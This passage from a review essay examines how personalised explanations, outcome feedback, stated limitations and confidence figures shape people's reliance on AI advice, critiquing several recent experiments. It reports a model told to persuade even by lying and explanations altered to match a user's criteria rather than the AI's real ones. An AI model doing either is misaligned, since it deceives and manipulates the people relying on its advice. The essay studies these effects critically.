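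Tailoring may still affect reliance, despite the similar rates. With about 70 initial approvers per assistant, the six-point gap between the highest and lowest rates has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant, so it can't show how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

Participants who were more familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" were more likely to follow the assistant, although they trusted it less.

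The study can't show whether anyone decided better or worse, because the budget had no correct answer and Yazan and colleagues deliberately gave both the experts and the assistant opinions instead of factual claims. A 57% switch rate would be alarming if the experts were right, but encouraging if they really had exaggerated the risks.

### Matching the reasons to the person

Explanations have more influence when the reasons themselves match what a person already considers important. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, first had 167 people make predictions without an AI, and inferred from their answers which criteria each person used. In the main part of the experiment, people made an initial decision, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and decided again. The AI's predictions were always its own, but the researchers changed the criteria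 in the explanation:

criteria shown = (1 − α) × the AI's criteria + α × the person's criteria

The explanation gives the AI's criteria when α is 0 and only the person's when α is 1. The second case is as if the planning aid had chosen west for an early arrival, then told a captain who cares most about safety that it had chosen west for safety.

The tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want another date. People agreed with the AI significantly more often about income once α reached 0.75, and about dating once it reached 0.25. Agreement about reoffending did not change, but trust and satisfaction rose in that task too. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that alignment in this high-stakes task raised people's ratings of the AI "without improving decisions".

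The adjustment did not depend on whether the AI was right, so it would tend to increase agreement with wrong advice as well as right advice. When the researchers revealed the adjustment, 71.8% of people objected to its use in high-stakes settings, and 95.2% said that users in those settings should be told about it.

People may even prefer familiar reasons to a familiar conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. In one, a parent must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For someone who puts family first, one advisor recommended family time because children need their parents present. Another also recommended family time, but to stay free for a bigger offer later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would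 help care for the children.

When choosing whom to ask for advice, people most often picked the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). They may have wanted a challenge from an advisor with the same values. The preference weakened when they considered using the advisors for new tasks. The share who wanted no advisor at all rose from 12% for consultation to 38% for acting on their behalf. Since the dilemmas had no right answers, the experiment shows which reasons attract people, but not whether those reasons lead them to good advice.

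### What would reconcile the results

The effect may depend on which part of the advice fits the person, which would explain much of the disagreement. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Komiak and Benbasat (2006) on shopping assistants, in which personalisation raised trust when the recommendations matched what users wanted. They also cite a 2026 study by Eder and colleagues in which people trusted an assistant more when it shared their opinions. In the flood experiment, by contrast, only the analogies fitted the person. Participants knew nothing about Harborview beforehand, so they had few opinions for an assistant to match.

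The evidence on political persuasion fits this account less well. Yazan and colleagues report that a personalised GPT-4 outperformed human persuaders in a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, but that personalisation made no difference in a 77,000-participant study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The choice of comparison may explain part of this difference. In three experiments by Lin and colleagues, everyone received personalised answers, and personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. When a fourth experiment added a group without personalisation, the difference between the groups was not significant. Language models are persuasive even without personalisation, so researchers who don't test an unpersonalised assistant can mistake the effect of its arguments for an effect of personalisation.

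An experiment to settle the question would have to vary the decision, the reasons and the wording separately, in a task with correct answers and enough wrong advice. Using relevant personal facts in the decision should raise the share of correct advice. Giving reasons based on the person's own criteria should make them accept more advice, both right and wrong. Familiar wording should have little effect, unless it helps people find mistakes.

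*Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) proposes instead making the system itself reason more like its users and report that reasoning faithfully. This would avoid the deception in Yang and colleagues' adjusted explanations and might make the system easier for people to check. But if the users' criteria were poor, the system would copy their mistakes, and they would be unlikely to notice a mistake they would have made themselves.

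The aid would be more useful to the captain if it showed which fact about him it had used and how that fact affected the recommendation, as in "East, because you have not sailed the western route and we assume 8 knots there." If he sailed that route last summer, he can correct the record and get a new recommendation.

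## How feedback, confidence figures and stated limits teach people when to rely on a system

A dispatcher who uses the planning aid every morning can learn the conditions in which it fails. To do so, she needs to know what the aid recommended each time, why, and how the trip turned out.

Suppose she keeps a log for 100 mornings, and the aid is right on 80 of them. If it displays only its recommendations, she can learn only that overall rate. If it also displays the age of its satellite image, she can divide the log by age and find that the aid was right on 57 of the 60 mornings when the image was less than three hours old, but on only 23 of the 40 when it was older. If she is right 70% of the time on her own, whatever the image's age, following the aid every morning gives 80 right decisions. Following it only when the image is less than three hours old, and deciding for herself otherwise,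 gives 85.

She could not have learned this from the reasons alone. She might have read "dense fog, image from midnight" 40 times without learning that an old image was a bad sign. Outcomes can also be hard to get. When she sends the boat west, she finds out when it arrives, but not when it would have arrived by the eastern route, unless another boat went that way.

### Advice with and without the right answers

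Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can judge an adviser without learning the right answers. In one experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them. About half of the students discussed each of the five questions with a language model. For the first four, the model either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. For the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure of. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the right answer after each question.

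| | Persuaded by a model that had been right four times | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers were much less willing to follow a model that had misled them. Among students who did not learn them, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Feedback had a similar effect on students who received only a one-line hint instead of a conversation, so people can learn how reliable an adviser is without being given reasons.

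But the model with the perfect record was wrong about the fifth question, and it persuaded 67% of the students who knew its record and 38% of those who didn't. Trusting the model was reasonable given its record, but a record shows how often an adviser is right, not which answer will be wrong. To recognize that the fifth answer was wrong, the students would have had to find the flaw in the model's argument.

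Reliance usually started high in these experiments and fell when people learned of the system's mistakes. Jones and colleagues instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible, even by lying, so its false claims may have been harder to spot than an assistant's unintentional mistakes.

People can also notice that an adviser is poor without acting on it. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students said that the model that had always been wrong made more mistakes than the one that had always been right. Yet the two persuaded them about equally often on the last question (89% and 90%). *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail: people may not change their beliefs about the AI, may change them too little, or may change them without changing how much they rely on it. If feedback keeps failing to change people's beliefs, more evidence may not be enough,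 and the system may need to present it differently, for instance as a running summary of the AI's performance. If beliefs change but reliance doesn't, people need help acting on their beliefs.

### A comparison of 74 studies

If people need to see outcomes to make use of explanations, experiments that withhold outcomes will underestimate how useful explanations can be. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone and found that only ten included any condition with outcome feedback. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice.

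Berger and colleagues measured synergy, which Fok and Weld call complementarity, in standard deviations. A score of zero means that people and an AI together do only as well as the better of the two would alone.

| Conditions | Number of results | Average synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
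| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The first two rows include results both with and without explanations. Berger and colleagues estimate that synergy was 0.34 higher with feedback than without (interval −0.01 to 0.69). Among results with explanations, the estimated difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. We would expect this if people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe.

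The third row doesn't show that explanations did harm. If an AI is better than people at a task, someone who always follows it has a synergy of zero, and someone who overrides it has a negative synergy if they are wrong to do so more often than right. The fourth row is encouraging, but its interval includes zero, and its 24 results come from at most ten studies.

None of the 74 studies compared people who received feedback with similar people who did not, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. For example, the original meta-analysis found positive synergy on tasks where people were better than the AI to begin with, and the studies with feedback may have used more of those tasks. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time accounting for one more characteristic of the studies, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. This makes each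 characteristic a less likely explanation on its own, but it doesn't rule out a combination or something nobody recorded. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

The experiments in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) varied outcome feedback. Feedback increased the weight people gave to the AI's predictions more reliably than interpretability did. But that weight doesn't show whether people relied on the AI more appropriately.

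Feedback also teaches less when it is late or noisy. A doctor may learn only months later whether a diagnosis was right, and a boat may arrive late because of engine trouble rather than the fog. Berger and colleagues therefore expect the benefit to depend on whether feedback is accurate and prompt, and whether the person can see the features that predict success.

### Telling people why a system fails

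Designers could spare people this slow learning by telling them in advance where the system is weak. In an early test of this idea, *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked people to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with help from an automated aid. People trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Worryingly, knowing the reason raised both trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

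Explaining why an aid makes mistakes can correct undue distrust of a good aid, but it can also excuse a bad one, because the reason for a mistake doesn't show how often it happens. If the dispatcher hears that the planning aid sometimes mistakes low cloud for fog, its last mistake will make sense to her, and she may forgive it. But the aid could make that mistake once a year or twice a week. A more useful warning would include the rate and the conditions, such as "right on 23 of 40 mornings when the image was more than three hours old". This is close to Lee and See's advice to show how past performance depends on the situation.

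A more recent experiment disclosed a limitation before people had seen any mistakes. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK each judge the output of an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in 15 photographs. The display gave a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the AI, and a map of the areas that had influenced the result.

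The researchers divided people into five groups and gave each a different introduction. One group saw no examples of the AI's predictions. Three others saw two examples each: two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth, the limitation group, saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's result.

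After each photograph, people rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. They also filled in a general trust questionnaire before and after the task. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and six measures of the AI's real performance, such as its accuracy on the photographs the person had seen.

The introductions did not reliably affect answers to the questionnaire. In the ratings of individual photographs, trust calibration differed significantly between the limitation group and the group without examples for only three of the six performance measures, and the calibration of estimated accuracy for only four. Ventura and colleagues count this as partial support for their prediction that disclosing limitations would calibrate trust best.

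Even calling this partial support may overstate the result. The limitation group's average trust in the individual predictions was about 73 out of 100, compared with about 67 for the group without examples. Higher ratings are closer to a high benchmark but further from a low one, so whether they are better calibrated depends on the benchmark chosen. The limitation group's trust also did not differ significantly from that of the group that saw the same kinds of example without the warning, so its higher trust may have come from receiving more information of any kind.

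The experiment did not show people's trust becoming better calibrated as they went through the 15 photographs. Trust fell very slightly, but the decline was no longer significant once the analysis took the introductions into account, and the researchers could not fit a reliable model of calibration over time. Participants never learned the true diagnoses, so they had almost nothing to learn from. The experiment therefore can't show that experience fails to calibrate trust.

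Ventura and colleagues also report that the set of photographs a person saw explained far more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did (about 31% against 3% for trust in individual predictions). They suggest that people noticed how good the predictions were. But part of this difference is arithmetic, because calibration was measured against the AI's accuracy, which varied with the photographs. Someone who rated every prediction at 70 would seem well calibrated if the AI was right about 70% of the photographs, but badly calibrated if it was right about half. The photographs explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

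### Confidence figures

A system can also report how sure it is of each recommendation. A confidence figure such as "60% confident" shows the dispatcher only how much doubt is reasonable, while an explanation such as "Fog, from a midnight image" shows only what to check. Confidence is calibrated if about 60% of the recommendations marked 60% are right.

People respond strongly to stated confidence, whether or not it is reliable. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People solved each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The AI was right about half of the puzzles. Its confidence matched its accuracy in eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), was misleading in seven, and was medium in the other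 five.

After people received the AI's advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when confidence favored the right answer, but by only 2 points when it favored the wrong one. In the second case, people were more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and much more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI had the right one.

Fregosi and colleagues describe this as a comparison of well calibrated and badly calibrated confidence, but calibration is a property of many predictions together. A system that is right in nine of every ten cases where it states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its high confidence is misleading in the tenth. Everyone in the experiment used the same AI, whose confidence ratings were almost useless. They were high when the advice was right, or low when it was wrong, in only eight of 15 cases. The experiment shows that people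 followed confident advice more than hesitant advice, but not how they would treat one AI with good confidence figures and another with bad ones. Everyone also saw the puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may partly explain why people followed confident advice more.

If an AI's confidence figures are wrong in a consistent way, people can learn to correct them. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's confidence in its answers about which colour of moving dots was most common. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could judge the AI only by its confidence. They judged 50 times whether the AI was right, and found out immediately each time whether they were correct.

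With ordinary confidence figures, people's accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten decisions to 86% in the last ten. They accepted more of the AI's right answers (from 72% to 90%) and fewer of its wrong ones (from 48% to 18%). These averages imply that sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, with little change in bias. People did just as well by the end when the AI was consistently overconfident or underconfident.

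Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model in which people translate the stated confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, of the probability that the AI is right:

log [v / (1 − v)] = b + w · log [c / (1 − c)]

Here b is baseline trust, and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence. After each outcome, people compare v with what happened (g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong) and adjust both numbers:

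b increases by α₁(g − v)

w increases by α₂(g − v) · log [c / (1 − c)]

The learning rates α₁ and α₂ set the size of each adjustment. At the start, the average person had a b of about 0.6 and a w of about 0.7, which means they expected an AI with 90% confidence to be right about 89% of the time. If that AI was wrong, their estimate would fall to about 82%, based on the learning rates for people with the overconfident AI. A series of confident mistakes would lower it much further.

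Learning was harder when the confidence figures were reversed, so that low confidence meant the AI was probably right. In that group, 44% of people failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 decisions, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The task was unusually favourable to learning in every group, because feedback was immediate and someone who used the figures perfectly could have been right 97% of the time.

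The evidence is less clear on whether confidence figures work well alongside explanations. In the Australian experiments, operators choosing between two vehicles gained nothing overall from seeing the aid's confidence. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications with an AI's help. Some saw a local explanation, which showed how features of the particular application affected the AI's decision, and others saw general rules or summaries of the AI's behaviour. When the AI was right, people agreed with it more often if its confidence was high or if they saw a local explanation, and the two effects added together.

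When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, local explanations reduced over-reliance among people who scored low on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, but increased it among people who scored high. Perhaps high scorers find a way to make sense of a weak reason, but the study did not test this.

The finding rests on only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041). The published numbers are also inconsistent. According to the text, local explanations reduced over-reliance from 28% to 11% in the first group and increased it from 17% to 24% in the second. The coefficients in the paper's table imply a drop from 81% to 62% in the first group and a rise from 67% to 80% in the second. The effects go in the same direction in both versions, but their sizes are too uncertain to guide a design.

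### Explanations that respond to trust

People's trust changes as they use a system, so an explanation that helps at one moment may do harm at another. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested an assistant that adapts to the user's trust. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. For each of 30 problems, people decided alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and decided again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

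Without any adaptation, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. (These figures cover only cases where the doctor and the AI had disagreed at first.)

The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but one used a real language model, Llama 3.1, to help with the science questions.

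| Llama 3.1, when person and AI disagreed at first | No adaptation | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final decisions right, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Results with the simulated AI were similar, both for doctors and for the public. Giving supporting reasons every time worked less well, and made doctors' decisions less accurate. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance, without any explanation.

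The explanations can change people's later trust, which weakens the comparison. Although the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the moments of low trust in one group may involve different people and problems from those in the other.

High trust can also be appropriate. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a person who rates their trust in it at 9 out of 10 is well calibrated, and arguments against its answers may lead them to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual ability instead of using fixed thresholds.

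A more practical objection is that the assistant must measure the person's trust reliably. In the experiments, people reported their trust after every problem, just after learning the right answer, but few people would want to rate their assistant that often. Their average willingness to switch to the AI's answer rose closely with reported trust, but averages hide differences between people. In the student support study described earlier, trust scores correlated only weakly with individual behaviour.

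Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate trust from the interaction itself, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The estimates correlated only moderately with the trust people reported (0.25 to 0.51). None scored above 0.5 at detecting moments of low or high trust, on a scale where 1 means finding every such moment without false alarms. An assistant that mistook an overly trusting doctor for a sceptical one would give her even more reasons to accept its diagnosis.
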